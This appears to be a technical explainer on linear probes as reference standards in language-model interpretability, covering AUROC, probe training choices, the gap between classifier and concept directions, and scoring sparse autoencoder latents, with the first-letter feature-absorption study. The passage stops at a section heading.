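# Linear probes as reference standards for concepts in language models: training, AUROC thresholds and the confound of probe difficulty

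## What is a linear probe, and why is it used as a stand-in for the truth?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal states of a neural network to detect some property of the network's input. With language models, the property might be that a word starts with the letter S, or that a sentence is in French. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained models work on the inside, use probes in two ways. The first is to detect information. If a probe can tell French from other languages at some point inside the model, then information about the language is present at that point. The second is to serve as a reference standard, which needs much more justification than detection does. A researcher trains a probe, takes it as the best available account of how the model represents French, and scores some other method by how well it agrees with the probe.

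### Activations, concepts and the formula

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation, x. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, researchers usually read x from the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this stream as a shared channel that each component of the model reads from and adds its output to. The activation at a given layer is therefore the sum of the input embedding and everything the layers up to that point have added. A concept here means a property that people can label. Models may well contain concepts that nobody has a word for, but a probe needs labels, so it can only detect concepts that people can name.

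The probe itself is one line of arithmetic:

score = w·x + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation x, and b is a constant. To compute w·x, multiply each number in x by its weight and add up the results. If the score is above a cutoff, usually zero, the probe predicts "present". Suppose activations had only two numbers, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. The activation (3, 1) would score 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the probe would predict "present", while (0, 2) would score −3, so it would predict "absent". The points that score zero form a flat boundary through the space of activations, and w is perpendicular to it. Scaling w to length one gives the probe direction.

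*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes how to find w and b. Researchers need a body of text, labels for some of its tokens and the activations at those tokens. They choose the weights that minimize a measure of classification error on one part of the data, then evaluate the result on data they did not use for fitting.

### The linear representation hypothesis

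The usual reason to expect a classifier this simple to find anything in a large network is the linear representation hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) states it informally as the idea that high-level concepts correspond to directions in a representation space. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) describes an activation as a constant plus a weighted sum of directions, one for each concept, where each weight is how strongly that concept is present. Models seem to hold far more concepts than an activation has numbers. Because of this crowding, called superposition, the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, so each concept interferes somewhat with the reading of the others.

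*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Some language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week around a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because it allows for features that aren't represented as directions. The survey also describes a case in which whether a feature appeared to be linearly represented depended on the choice of label. Researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello and fitted linear probes to its activations to tell white stones from black, but the probes reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when they fitted probes to the same activations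 to tell the current player's stones from the opponent's.

Lee and colleagues therefore tie the claim to one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset. A feature counts as linearly represented there if some weights and bias bring the expected error of a linear readout below a stated tolerance, so a good enough probe is sufficient to establish the claim. This makes the claim testable but modest, because it doesn't cover what the model does with the information. They treat use as a separate condition, which only an intervention on the activation can satisfy. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) also distinguishes features stored as directions from features a linear decoder can read, and derives a quantitative gap between what linear and non-linear decoding can achieve, so a failed linear probe is weak evidence that a model lacks a concept.

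### The label, the prediction and the feature

Probes require someone to pick the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to do without that: it is a network that researchers train, with no labels at all, to rebuild activations from a few active units. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write its basic form as two equations, an encoder and a decoder:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

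x̂ = W_D h + b_D

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the size of the entries of h, which pushes most of them to zero. Each entry of h is a latent. A latent has an encoder direction (its row of W_E), which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction (its column of W_D), which is added to the reconstruction when it does. Before the ReLU, a latent computes w·x + b, so it is a linear probe trained without a chosen target.

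A researcher with a trained SAE may want to know whether one of its thousands of latents is the model's own variable for "starts with S". Karvonen and colleagues note that language models come without ground-truth labels for their internal features, which is why SAE training relies on proxies such as sparsity and reconstruction error. Researchers can, however, get as many labels for text as they like. Spelling settles whether "short" starts with S, but it doesn't show which internal variable, if any, the model uses when asked for the word's first letter. A probe seems to connect text labels to internal variables, because it is trained to predict facts about the text from the model's activations.

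The label, the probe's prediction and the model's feature are easy to confuse. The label is a fact about the text, the prediction is the output of a formula fitted to activations, and the feature is a variable that the model itself represents and computes with. "Ground truth" is an exact term for the label, at least where a rule such as spelling fixes it, but applying it to the prediction or the feature is an assumption. Papers also differ in what they call a feature. Gurnee and colleagues and Lee and colleagues use the word for the property that people label, whereas Bolik and colleagues keep the distinction clear by reserving it for what the model operates on and calling the SAE's learned units latents.

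A held-out score measures how often a probe's predictions are wrong, but not whether they match the feature. They can differ from it because the probe has picked up a neighbouring concept. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If its training data contain only the names of politicians and other people, the probe cannot separate a feature for politicians from one that responds to all political content. If the negative examples are random tokens instead, it cannot separate a feature for politicians from one for people in general. Both probes could still score very well on test data with the same make-up as their training data.

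The model may also represent the information without ever using it. Barez and colleagues mention leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Even when the model uses the concept and the probe predicts it perfectly, the probe's direction need not match the direction along which the model writes the concept. Suppose a layer writes concept A along (1, 0) and concept B along (1, 1). An activation with an amount a of A and an amount c of B is then (a + c, c). The weights (1, −1) return exactly a for any c, so they make a perfect probe for A. But the cosine similarity between (1, −1) and (1, 0) is 0.71, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. A probe along (1, 0) would return a + c, which mixes the two concepts.

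*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives a general reason why probe weights and directions written into the activations are different kinds of object. If we re-describe the activations with an invertible linear map A, a written direction v becomes Av, but the probe weights w must become the inverse transpose of A times w to return the same scores. Treating one as the other therefore requires an extra assumption about how to measure lengths and angles, even though both have the same number of entries. An SAE's encoder directions transform like probe weights and its decoder directions like written directions, so any cosine between a probe and a decoder direction depends on that assumption.

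Probes are used as a standard partly because their labels are easy to obtain and anyone can check them. Fitting a probe also searches over every direction in the activation space at once, so if a clean linear readout of the concept exists, a well-fitted probe should come close to it. A linear probe is also simple, which leaves it much less room than a large non-linear classifier to compute the concept for itself from scraps of other information. If a classifier did that, its success would be weak evidence about the model. These are decent reasons to trust a good probe's predictions as an approximation to what a linear readout can achieve. They are weaker reasons to trust its direction, and they give almost no support to the claim that the model uses the information the probe reads.

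### Precision, recall, F1 and AUROC

Researchers judge a probe by comparing its predictions with the labels on held-out examples. Let TP be the number of positives that the probe flags correctly, FP the number of negatives that it flags by mistake, and FN the number of positives that it misses. Then:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

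Precision is the share of flagged examples that are positive, recall is the share of positives that the probe catches, and F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. If 50 of 1,000 tokens start with S (a prevalence of 5%) and a probe flags 60 tokens, 45 of them correctly, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.82. Its accuracy is 98%, but a classifier that never flags anything would reach 95%. Gurnee and colleagues also treat precision and recall as hints about how broad a feature is. High recall with low precision may mean that the model's feature is more general than the label, while high precision with low recall may mean that it is narrower, such as a feature for French nouns when the label is French text.

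Unlike these numbers, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on where one puts the cutoff. The curve plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives wrongly flagged as the cutoff falls. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.

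With a handful of examples, AUROC can be found by counting. If three positives score 3, 2 and 0.5, and three negatives score 1, 0 and −1, there are nine pairs of a positive and a negative. The positive scores higher in every pair except 0.5 and 1, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Flagging every score above zero gives a precision of 0.75, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.86. Raising the cutoff to 1.5 gives a precision of 1, a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.80, but the AUROC is still 0.89. Changing b or multiplying w by a positive number doesn't change the AUROC either, because neither reorders the scores, so on a given test set it depends only on the probe's direction.

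A formula connects AUROC to the distance between the two groups of scores. Assume that positive and negative scores each follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ, and let d′ be the gap between the two means in units of σ. The difference between a random positive score and a random negative one is then also normal, with mean d′σ and standard deviation σ√2. The probability that this difference exceeds zero is

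AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A gap of one standard deviation gives 0.76, two give 0.92 and three give 0.98. Equal gaps in AUROC are thus far from equal gaps in separation: near the top of the scale, large changes in d′ barely move it. Real scores need not be normal or equally spread, and the formula is then only a guide.

### How probes came to be a yardstick

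The term "probe" in this sense goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), a study of image classifiers. Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer without changing the network. On ResNet-50, a deep image model, the probes' validation error fell almost continuously, from 0.99 on the raw input to 0.31 at the last layer listed. No layer can contain more information about the image than the one before it, so a probe measures how easily a linear classifier can use the information rather than how much there is. A drop in probe error also doesn't prove that the network has learned anything. In a small network for handwritten digits, layers with random weights cut the probe's test error from 8% to 2% before any training.

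Within a few years, researchers in natural language processing were using probes to test whether parts of speech, semantic roles or sentence length could be recovered from a layer's activations. In the same period, researchers began to question what a high score meant and introduced checks such as control tasks, which train the probe on random labels to see how well it scores when there is no concept to find.

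Gurnee and colleagues then used probes to find the parts of a network that carry a concept. A k-sparse probe may use only k neurons, so with k = 1, training it means finding the single neuron that best predicts the label. They trained these probes for more than 100 properties on seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the middle layers, they found what looked like dedicated neurons for properties such as "this is Python code". In the early layers, many properties seemed to be spread over shared neurons.

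Replacing neurons with SAE latents produced a test for sparse autoencoders. In their benchmark, Karvonen and colleagues select the k latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, fit a linear probe to those latents alone, and report its accuracy. The text labels remain the standard in this test, and the probe only measures how well the latents predict them. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) fitted one probe per letter of the alphabet to the full activation, took the latent whose encoder direction was closest to each probe as the SAE's candidate for that letter, and compared the F1 scores of the two. The comparison helped them identify feature absorption, in which a general latent does not activate because a more specific one carries its direction. It also made the probe direction part of the standard, since that direction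 determined which latent represented each letter.

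## How is a probe trained, and which choices change the direction it finds?

Once a probe's direction is part of the standard, so is every choice made in training the probe. Some of these choices hardly matter, but others change the direction a lot while barely affecting the AUROC, so the AUROC alone is not enough to detect this.

The procedure for training a probe is fairly settled. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) followed it on an unusually large scale, training probes for 113 yes-or-no classification tasks on activations from Gemma-2-9B, an open language model with about nine billion parameters. They repeated their core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

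### Building the labelled set

A probe learns whatever separates the examples labelled 1 from those labelled 0, whether or not that difference is the intended one. In the data of Kantamneni and colleagues, the labels record, for example, whether a text contains the phrase "living room", whether a headline ran on a front page, or whether one sentence follows from another. One of their datasets contrasts texts by people with texts by ChatGPT. The probes read the last token, which was more often a full stop in the ChatGPT texts and a space in the human texts. A plain probe scored an AUROC of 0.975, but on millions of tokens of unrelated text it responded most strongly to punctuation. In three datasets of news topics, a single SAE latent that tracked text length reached an AUROC of about 0.99.

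Wrong labels are another problem. Kantamneni and colleagues had three large language models judge 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical English, and the majority verdict contradicted 25% of the labels. Missing labels can distort a score even more. In *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1*, Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026) probed a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. Their probe for helices reached an F1 of 0.85 with labels computed for every position in a protein, but only 0.41 on the same activations with labels from a curated database that leaves most positions blank. In the second case, 90% of the apparent false positives were in fact helices.

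Researchers can also check the labels against the model's own answers. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and kept an email only if the model leaned towards the right answer when asked directly. This brings the label closer to something the model represents, but it also removes the cases the model gets wrong, so the scores describe an easier version of the task.

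### Choosing the token and the layer

A prompt of 200 tokens in a model with 40 layers yields 8,000 activations, and a basic probe uses one of them. Kantamneni and colleagues used the last token's activation, which can contain information from all the earlier tokens. They also trained a probe that learns how much weight to give each token, and it did better on some concepts. AUROC rose from 0.780 to 0.872 for telling whether a place is in Manhattan and from 0.787 to 0.851 for happiness in tweets, but stayed at about 0.70 for a set of common-sense questions.

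No token position is best for every model and benchmark. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates correct programs from faulty ones, and tested it by using it to pick the one correct program out of four. With the model OpenCoder on the BigCodeBench benchmark, the mean-difference direction (defined below) was right 48.6% of the time at the last token and 74.8% when they averaged activations over the whole program. With the model Mistral on the HumanEval benchmark, the last token was more accurate, at 64.6% compared with 49.8% for averaging. The wording of the prompt also affected which direction they found.

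Choosing the layer risks tuning to the test data. If a researcher tries 40 layers and reports the best test score, part of that score is luck. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore choose the layer on separate validation data and report the best test accuracy across layers only as an upper bound. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B for all their tasks because plain probes did best there on average, though another layer may be better for a particular concept.

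### Standardising the activations and fitting the weights

Some of the numbers in an activation vary much more than others. Many researchers therefore standardise them before fitting. If m_j and s_j are the mean and standard deviation of the j-th number over the training examples, standardising replaces x_j with

z_j = (x_j − m_j) / s_j

Standardising the activations matters because the fitting step penalises all weights at the same rate. Without it, a number with a small range needs a large weight to have any influence, and that weight is penalised more. The fitted weights v apply to the standardised activation z, so the weights for the original activation are w_j = v_j / s_j, where s_j is the standard deviation of the j-th number. Skipping this conversion gives a different direction. If v = (1, 1) and s = (1, 10), the correct weights are (1, 0.1), whose cosine similarity with v is only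 0.77. Jedryszek and colleagues convert their weights before using them as directions.

Most researchers fit the weights by logistic regression, which turns each score into a probability and penalises confident mistakes. Writing x for the activation, standardised or not, and y for the label, the procedure minimises

p_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x_i + b)))

L(w, b) = (1/n) Σ_i c_i [−y_i log p_i − (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)] + λ‖w‖²

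The sum runs over the n training examples, and c_i is an optional weight for each one. A positive example given a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, while one given 0.1 adds 2.30. The last term, an L2 penalty, is λ times the sum of the probe's squared weights. An L1 penalty uses the weights' absolute values instead, which sets many of them to exactly zero.

Probes need a penalty because activations have thousands of entries and training sets are often smaller than that. With more entries than examples, a linear boundary can almost always separate the training data perfectly, whatever the labels are. Logistic regression without a penalty would then increase the weights indefinitely. Even with a penalty, a perfect training score is weak evidence that a probe will work on new data. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (Nolting, Schild and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an image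 model that recognises individual gorillas also represents their sex. The probe's AUROC was 1.00 on the training images and at most 0.91 on gorillas it had not seen.

Setting the slope of the loss to zero shows where the direction comes from. At the minimum,

w = (1 / 2λn) Σ_i c_i (y_i − p_i) x_i

The weights are a sum of training activations, each multiplied by the error the probe still makes on it. When the probe classifies an example easily, its predicted probability p is close to the label y and the example contributes little, so difficult examples have the most influence on the direction. In Nolting and colleagues' data, for example, blackbacks (maturing male gorillas that are hard to tell from adult females by eye) were four times as common among the images that contributed most to the probe as in the full dataset.

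The penalty's effect on the direction follows from the same formula. With a very large λ, the weights stay near zero, so every p is close to the overall share of positives. All positives then count equally, as do all negatives, and w points from the average negative activation to the average positive one. With a small λ, the examples that are hardest to classify have the most influence on w. Changing the penalty therefore changes which examples define the concept, even if the score barely moves. When Nolting and colleagues varied the penalty over several orders of magnitude, the held-out AUROC changed by only 0.008 on average in the second half of the network, but the set of images that made up the probe changed.

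Reported penalties can also be misleading when probes have training sets of different sizes. The software library scikit-learn sets the penalty through its inverse, C, and sums the loss over examples instead of averaging it, so in the notation above, λ = 1/(2nC). With C = 1, a probe trained on 100 examples has ten times the λ of one trained on 1,000.

### Choosing the penalty and holding out data

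Researchers choose the penalty by fitting the probe with several values and keeping the one that does best on data not used to fit it. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten values of C between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁵ and compared them by AUROC. With more than 128 examples, they set aside a fifth for this comparison. With 13 to 128, they used six-fold cross-validation, splitting the data into six parts and scoring each part with a probe fitted on the other five. With 4 to 12, they left out two examples at a time, and with three or fewer they could only use the training score. They then scored the chosen probe on a separate test set. These test sets averaged 1,945 examples and always had at least 100, which helps because AUROC is uncertain when the test set is small.

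Holding out examples at random isn't enough if the examples come in related groups. With several photographs of one gorilla in both the training and test sets, a probe could classify the animal's sex by recognising the individual. Nolting and colleagues therefore kept all images of an individual on the same side of the split. Jedryszek and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation and kept all positions in a protein together. They also recomputed the means and standard deviations within each fold to exclude information from the test proteins. Different proteins can still have similar sequences, so they checked for overlap and found that only 18 of their 486 proteins were more than 30% identical to a training protein. In text, the related examples might be sentences from the same template or document, or forms of the same word.

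The right grouping depends on which other features could reveal the label. Nolting and colleagues also probed a model for the sex of polar bears, in a dataset where two of the zoos had only females. With only one bear held out at a time, the probe could use the background to identify the zoo and so predict the sex. They therefore held out whole zoos as well. The AUROC peaked at 1.0, but that test contained only two bears, so they treat the result as preliminary.

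### Plain probes against probes on SAE latents

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs make probes better. They selected k latents in the same way as Karvonen and colleagues, with k = 16 and k = 128, but read them only at the last token, and fitted logistic regression with an L1 penalty. They compared these probes with methods trained directly on the activations, including logistic regression with an L2 penalty, nearest neighbours and small neural networks. Logistic regression most often had the highest test AUROC among the methods trained on activations.

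Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who picks a method by its validation AUROC, then scored that method on the test set. Comparing the best SAE probe with the best plain probe on the test set would have favoured whichever group had more entries. They measured how the test AUROC changed when they added SAE probes to the practitioner's options. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUROC fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge a small leak, since they used average test scores to choose k and the SAEs, but this should have favoured the SAE probes, if either group.

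They then made the tasks harder in four ways, in the hope that latents tuned to single concepts would help when the data were poor:

| Condition | What they varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Data scarcity | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positives, in training and test | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels corrupted | Worse than logistic regression on average |
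| Covariate shift | Eight tasks with altered test texts, such as translations | Often worse than logistic regression |

The shifted tests show that a high score can hide a failure to generalize. For the phrase "living room", one latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French text. It was most active on the English phrase and did not respond to the French one. The method for choosing probes also failed when there was very little data. Several probes had perfect validation scores, and the practitioner ended up with SAE probes mainly because the rules broke ties in their favor.

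SAE probes on the last token beat plain probes on only 2.2% of tasks. This rose to 19.6% when Kantamneni and colleagues let the SAE probes use the maximum of each latent over all tokens, while the plain probes still used a single token. It fell to 8.7% once the plain probes could also use the whole text, through the learned token weights described above, so more than half of the apparent gain had come from giving one side more tokens. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who needs a reference standard, because a plain logistic probe on the activations was rarely worse than a probe on SAE latents, but it doesn't show that the plain probe finds the direction the model itself uses.

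### What few positive examples do to the fit

Many concepts are rare. If 5 of 1,755 training examples are positive, almost all the terms in the unweighted loss come from negatives. The usual remedy is to set c_i to n/(2n₊) for each positive and n/(2n₋) for each negative, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. Each positive in this example then counts as much as 350 negatives. With plenty of data, and if a linear probe describes the probabilities correctly, these weights change only the constant b, which doesn't affect AUROC. With few positives, they also change the direction, because the five positives carry half the total weight and the probe is fitted to whatever they happen to share.

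Weighting doesn't add information about what positives look like. Suppose activations have 1,000 numbers, each with independent noise of variance 1, and the true class means are 5 units apart. If a researcher estimates the direction by subtracting one sample mean from the other, the squared length of the error is about 1,000 × (1/n₊ + 1/n₋). With 5 positives and 5 negatives, that is 400, while the squared distance between the true means is only 25. The estimated direction has a cosine of about 0.24 with the true one and an AUROC of 0.80. With 5 positives and a very large number of negatives, the squared error falls to 200, the cosine rises to 0.33 and the AUROC to 0.88. With 100 positives, the AUROC is above 0.99 whether there are 100 negatives or a very large number, but the extra negatives still raise the cosine from 0.75 to 0.85. A near-perfect AUROC can therefore hide a large error in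 the direction.

Tyagi and Heimersheim found a similar pattern in AUROC. They compared balanced training sets with sets that had few positives and many negatives (1,750 for detecting spam and 340 for detecting dishonest answers). They used class weights and fixed the penalty setting C at 1, reasoning that someone with three examples of a rare behaviour needs them all for training. With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty, averaged over the five best types of probe. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007.

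The gains did not clearly carry over to new data. On text-message spam, the AUROC of probes trained on the email data rose by 0.012 with few positives and fell by 0.011 with more, while the share of spam they caught at a false-alarm rate of 1% fell in both cases. Doubling the positives with emails written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but performance declined at ten or twenty times the original number, probably because the probes were learning the generator's style. Spam is also an easy concept for a large model, and Tyagi and Heimersheim warn that success with it doesn't guarantee success with novel kinds of misbehaviour.

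### The best classifier and the direction of the concept

Logistic regression is not the only way to get a direction. A simpler one is difference-in-means, which subtracts the average negative activation from the average positive one:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

It has no penalty to choose and involves no optimisation. A third option corrects the mean difference for the way the entries of the activation vary together within each class. If Σ is the matrix of those variances and covariances, the corrected direction is

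w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

When both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance Σ, this method, linear discriminant analysis, gives the highest AUROC any direction can reach, and logistic regression with a weak penalty approaches that AUROC as the training data grow.

A case with two numbers shows how far these directions can diverge. Let the class means differ by (1, 0), so that the concept moves activations along the first axis only. Let each number have a variance of 1 within each class, with a covariance of 0.8 between them:

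Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

The mean-difference direction is (1, 0). Along it, the class means are 1 apart and the standard deviation within each class is 1, so d′ = 1 and the AUROC is Φ(1/√2) = 0.76. The second number contains no information about the concept by itself, but it predicts most of the noise in the first. Subtracting 0.8 times the second number from the first leaves the class means 1 apart and cuts the variance to 1 − 2(0.8)(0.8) + 0.8² = 0.36, which is a standard deviation of 0.6. This raises d′ to 1/0.6 = 1.67 and the AUROC to 0.88.

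| Direction | Gap between classes | Standard deviation | AUROC | Cosine with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), mean difference | 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| (1, −0.4), partly corrected | 1 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| (1, −0.8), fully corrected | 1 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The best classifier is therefore the worst estimate of how the concept moves activations, because its second weight is there to cancel noise. If a latent's decoder wrote the concept perfectly, along (1, 0), it would have a cosine of only 0.78 with this probe, and someone who used the probe as a reference would score the latent too low. As the formula for w implied, a strong penalty pulls logistic regression back towards (1, 0). The penalty therefore partly determines whether the probe finds the direction that best classifies the concept or the direction in which the concept moves activations.

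Neuroscientists met the same problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe and colleagues (2014) distinguish the weights that extract a signal from the activation pattern, which is how that signal appears in the data. A large weight can belong to a sensor that records only noise. They compute the pattern by multiplying the weights by the covariance of the data. In the example, Σ times (1, −0.8) is (0.36, 0), which points along the first axis. Using the covariance of both classes together would change the length of this vector but not its direction.

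For the best linear classifier, this conversion returns the mean difference, so it is simpler to compute that directly. But as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, the mean difference includes everything that differs systematically between the two classes, even properties that merely accompany the concept. Suppose the concept moves activations by (1, 0), and a second property, present in 70% of the positives and 30% of the negatives, moves them by (0, 1). The mean difference is then (1, 0.4), and more data with the same proportions will not correct it. The mean difference recovers the concept's direction only if the concept is the only property that differs systematically between the classes.

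### Detection and steering in practice

How much correcting for covariance helps depends on the data. For the sex of gorillas, logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.77 for difference-in-means. Under a normal approximation, these values correspond to gaps between the classes of about 1.9 and 1.0 standard deviations. A support vector machine, another optimised linear classifier, gave almost the same AUROC as logistic regression and almost the same direction in the later layers. Whether the probe was optimised therefore mattered much more than which of the two optimised classifiers was used.

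*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found difference-in-means much more competitive in language models. The benchmark covers 500 concepts at each of four sites (two layers in each of two Gemma models). For each concept, a language model writes the positive examples, and each method that needs labels gets 144 training examples, half positive. The linear probe treats every token in a positive text as positive. A text's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. The test set includes hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. Methods that read activations, such as difference-in-means, detected concepts best, ahead of prompting a model. SAE latents did much worse. Synthetic texts that make a concept prominent probably separate the classes so widely that correcting for correlated noise helps little, which would explain the contrast with the gorillas.

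The second half of the benchmark tests steering. Wu and colleagues add a multiple of the direction to the model's activations while it generates text, and a language model judges whether the text expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. Neither difference-in-means nor the linear probe was competitive, though difference-in-means did better than the SAEs. The only competitive activation-based method was one that Wu and colleagues had trained with a loss that rewards both detecting the concept and producing text that contains it. A direction fitted only to detect a concept is not optimized for producing it.

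Probe directions can still work for steering. When Nolting and colleagues added their logistic direction for sex to the gorilla model's activations, 24% of the test images switched from matching an animal of the same sex to matching one of the opposite sex. Random directions caused this switch in fewer than 4% of cases. In the protein model, Jedryszek and colleagues found that adding the direction for helices raised their predicted share by 0.039, and adding the direction for coils, the irregular stretches between regular structures, raised theirs by 0.061. Their direction for strands, another common structure, identified strands in unseen proteins with an F1 of 0.78, but adding it did not change the share of strands at any of the 13 layers they tried. They hypothesize that strands depend on pairs of positions, which the model tracks in a separate set of activations that their edits could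 not reach.

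## How are sparse autoencoder latents scored against a probe?

To score a sparse autoencoder's latents against a probe for a concept, a researcher first chooses which of the thousands of latents is supposed to represent the concept, then measures how well it does. The probe can influence both steps, even when the final score is calculated from the text labels.

### Finding the latent that matches

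The simplest rule is to pick the latent whose encoder direction has the highest cosine similarity with the probe direction. This finds the latent whose response to the model's activations is most like the probe's. Using decoder directions instead can pick a different latent, the one that adds the most to the reconstruction along the probe direction per unit of activation.

A k-sparse probe with k = 1 uses labelled examples to select a single latent. Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe on all the latents at once, with an L1 penalty, and took the latent with the largest positive weight. Karvonen and colleagues, in their 35 text classification tasks, chose the latent by the difference in average activation between classes. Unlike these two methods, the cosine rule doesn't consider how the latent behaves on real data, so it could in principle choose one that points in the right direction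 but has such a high firing threshold that it almost never fires.

Chanin and colleagues found nearly identical F1 scores for first letters whether they chose latents by encoder cosine or by a k-sparse probe, because for most letters one or two latents stood out clearly from the rest. They used the cosine because it is simpler and takes less computation. But first letters are an unusually clear concept, and where no latent stands out, the two rules can select different latents. The SAE's score then depends partly on which rule the researcher used.

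### The first-letter study

Chanin and colleagues took the tokens containing only English letters, with or without a leading space, from the vocabulary of Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about two billion parameters. They put each token in a prompt that gave a few other words with their first letters, then asked for the first letter of this one. They trained 26 logistic probes, one per letter, on the activations at the word itself for 80% of the tokens. They kept the other 20% to test both the probes and the SAEs.

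They also checked that Gemma-2-2B could identify first letters, since a latent might otherwise miss a word only because the model couldn't do the task. The model identified first letters well for tokens of every length, although it was worse at spelling out longer words in full.

The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind that includes SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for each layer of the model. For each letter, the latent whose encoder direction had the highest cosine similarity with the probe became the SAE's classifier. It predicts "yes" when it fires and "no" when it doesn't. At this stage, its precision, recall and F1 are calculated by comparing these predictions with the word's spelling rather than the probe's output.

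No SAE matched the probes. The gap depended on L0, the average number of latents that fire on a token. Latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0. The average F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these values as optimal, because the best L0 varied by letter and was lowest for rare letters such as Z.

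F1 alone does not show this pattern. A latent with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.71 has an F1 of 0.81 and misses 29% of the words it should fire on. If the two values are swapped, F1 is still 0.81, but 29% of the words the latent fires on are false positives.

The comparison also favours the probe because its cutoff comes from the labels, whereas the latent's cutoff comes from SAE training, which doesn't use them. Part of a gap in F1 may therefore come from a badly placed cutoff rather than from a latent that ranks words badly. A fairer test would fit a new cutoff for the latent on the training words. This wouldn't help with words on which the latent is exactly zero, since no cutoff can separate them from the many other words that also score zero.

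### The word that latent 6510 missed

In a layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looked like a good detector for "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", even though the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word such as "short" and "SHORT", fired instead.

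Latent 1085's decoder direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But on "short" it fired about five times as strongly as latent 6510 usually does on words with S. These two factors multiply, so latent 1085 added about as much of the probe direction as latent 6510 would have.

This alone doesn't show that the model gets the letter from latent 1085. Chanin and colleagues tested that by ablation, which means setting one latent to zero and measuring how the model's answer changes. They first inserted the SAE into the model and added back its reconstruction error, so that the insertion itself changed nothing. They then measured

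m = g_y − (1/25) Σ g_l

Here g_y is the logit of the correct letter, the raw score that the model gives it as the next token, and the sum runs over the logits of the other 25 letters. If a latent helps the model name the correct letter, setting that latent to zero should lower m. Ablating latent 1085 on "short" changed m by more than 6, while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5.

There was still an obvious objection. Latent 1085 represents the whole word "short", and removing it might confuse the model for reasons unrelated to the probe. So they removed the probe direction from the latent's decoder direction before ablating it. If d is the decoder direction and p is the probe direction, both of length one, what remains is

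d − (d·p) p

This remainder is at right angles to the probe, and ablating it had no significant effect. The decoder's cosine with the probe is 0.12, so the part along the probe makes up only 0.12², or about 1.4%, of the decoder's squared length. That part still accounted for almost all of the effect on spelling.

The second ablation is also good evidence for the probe. Removing the probe direction removed the latent's influence on the model's answer, so the model seems to use something along that direction, at least for this word, layer and prompt.

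### Why the autoencoder leaves a gap

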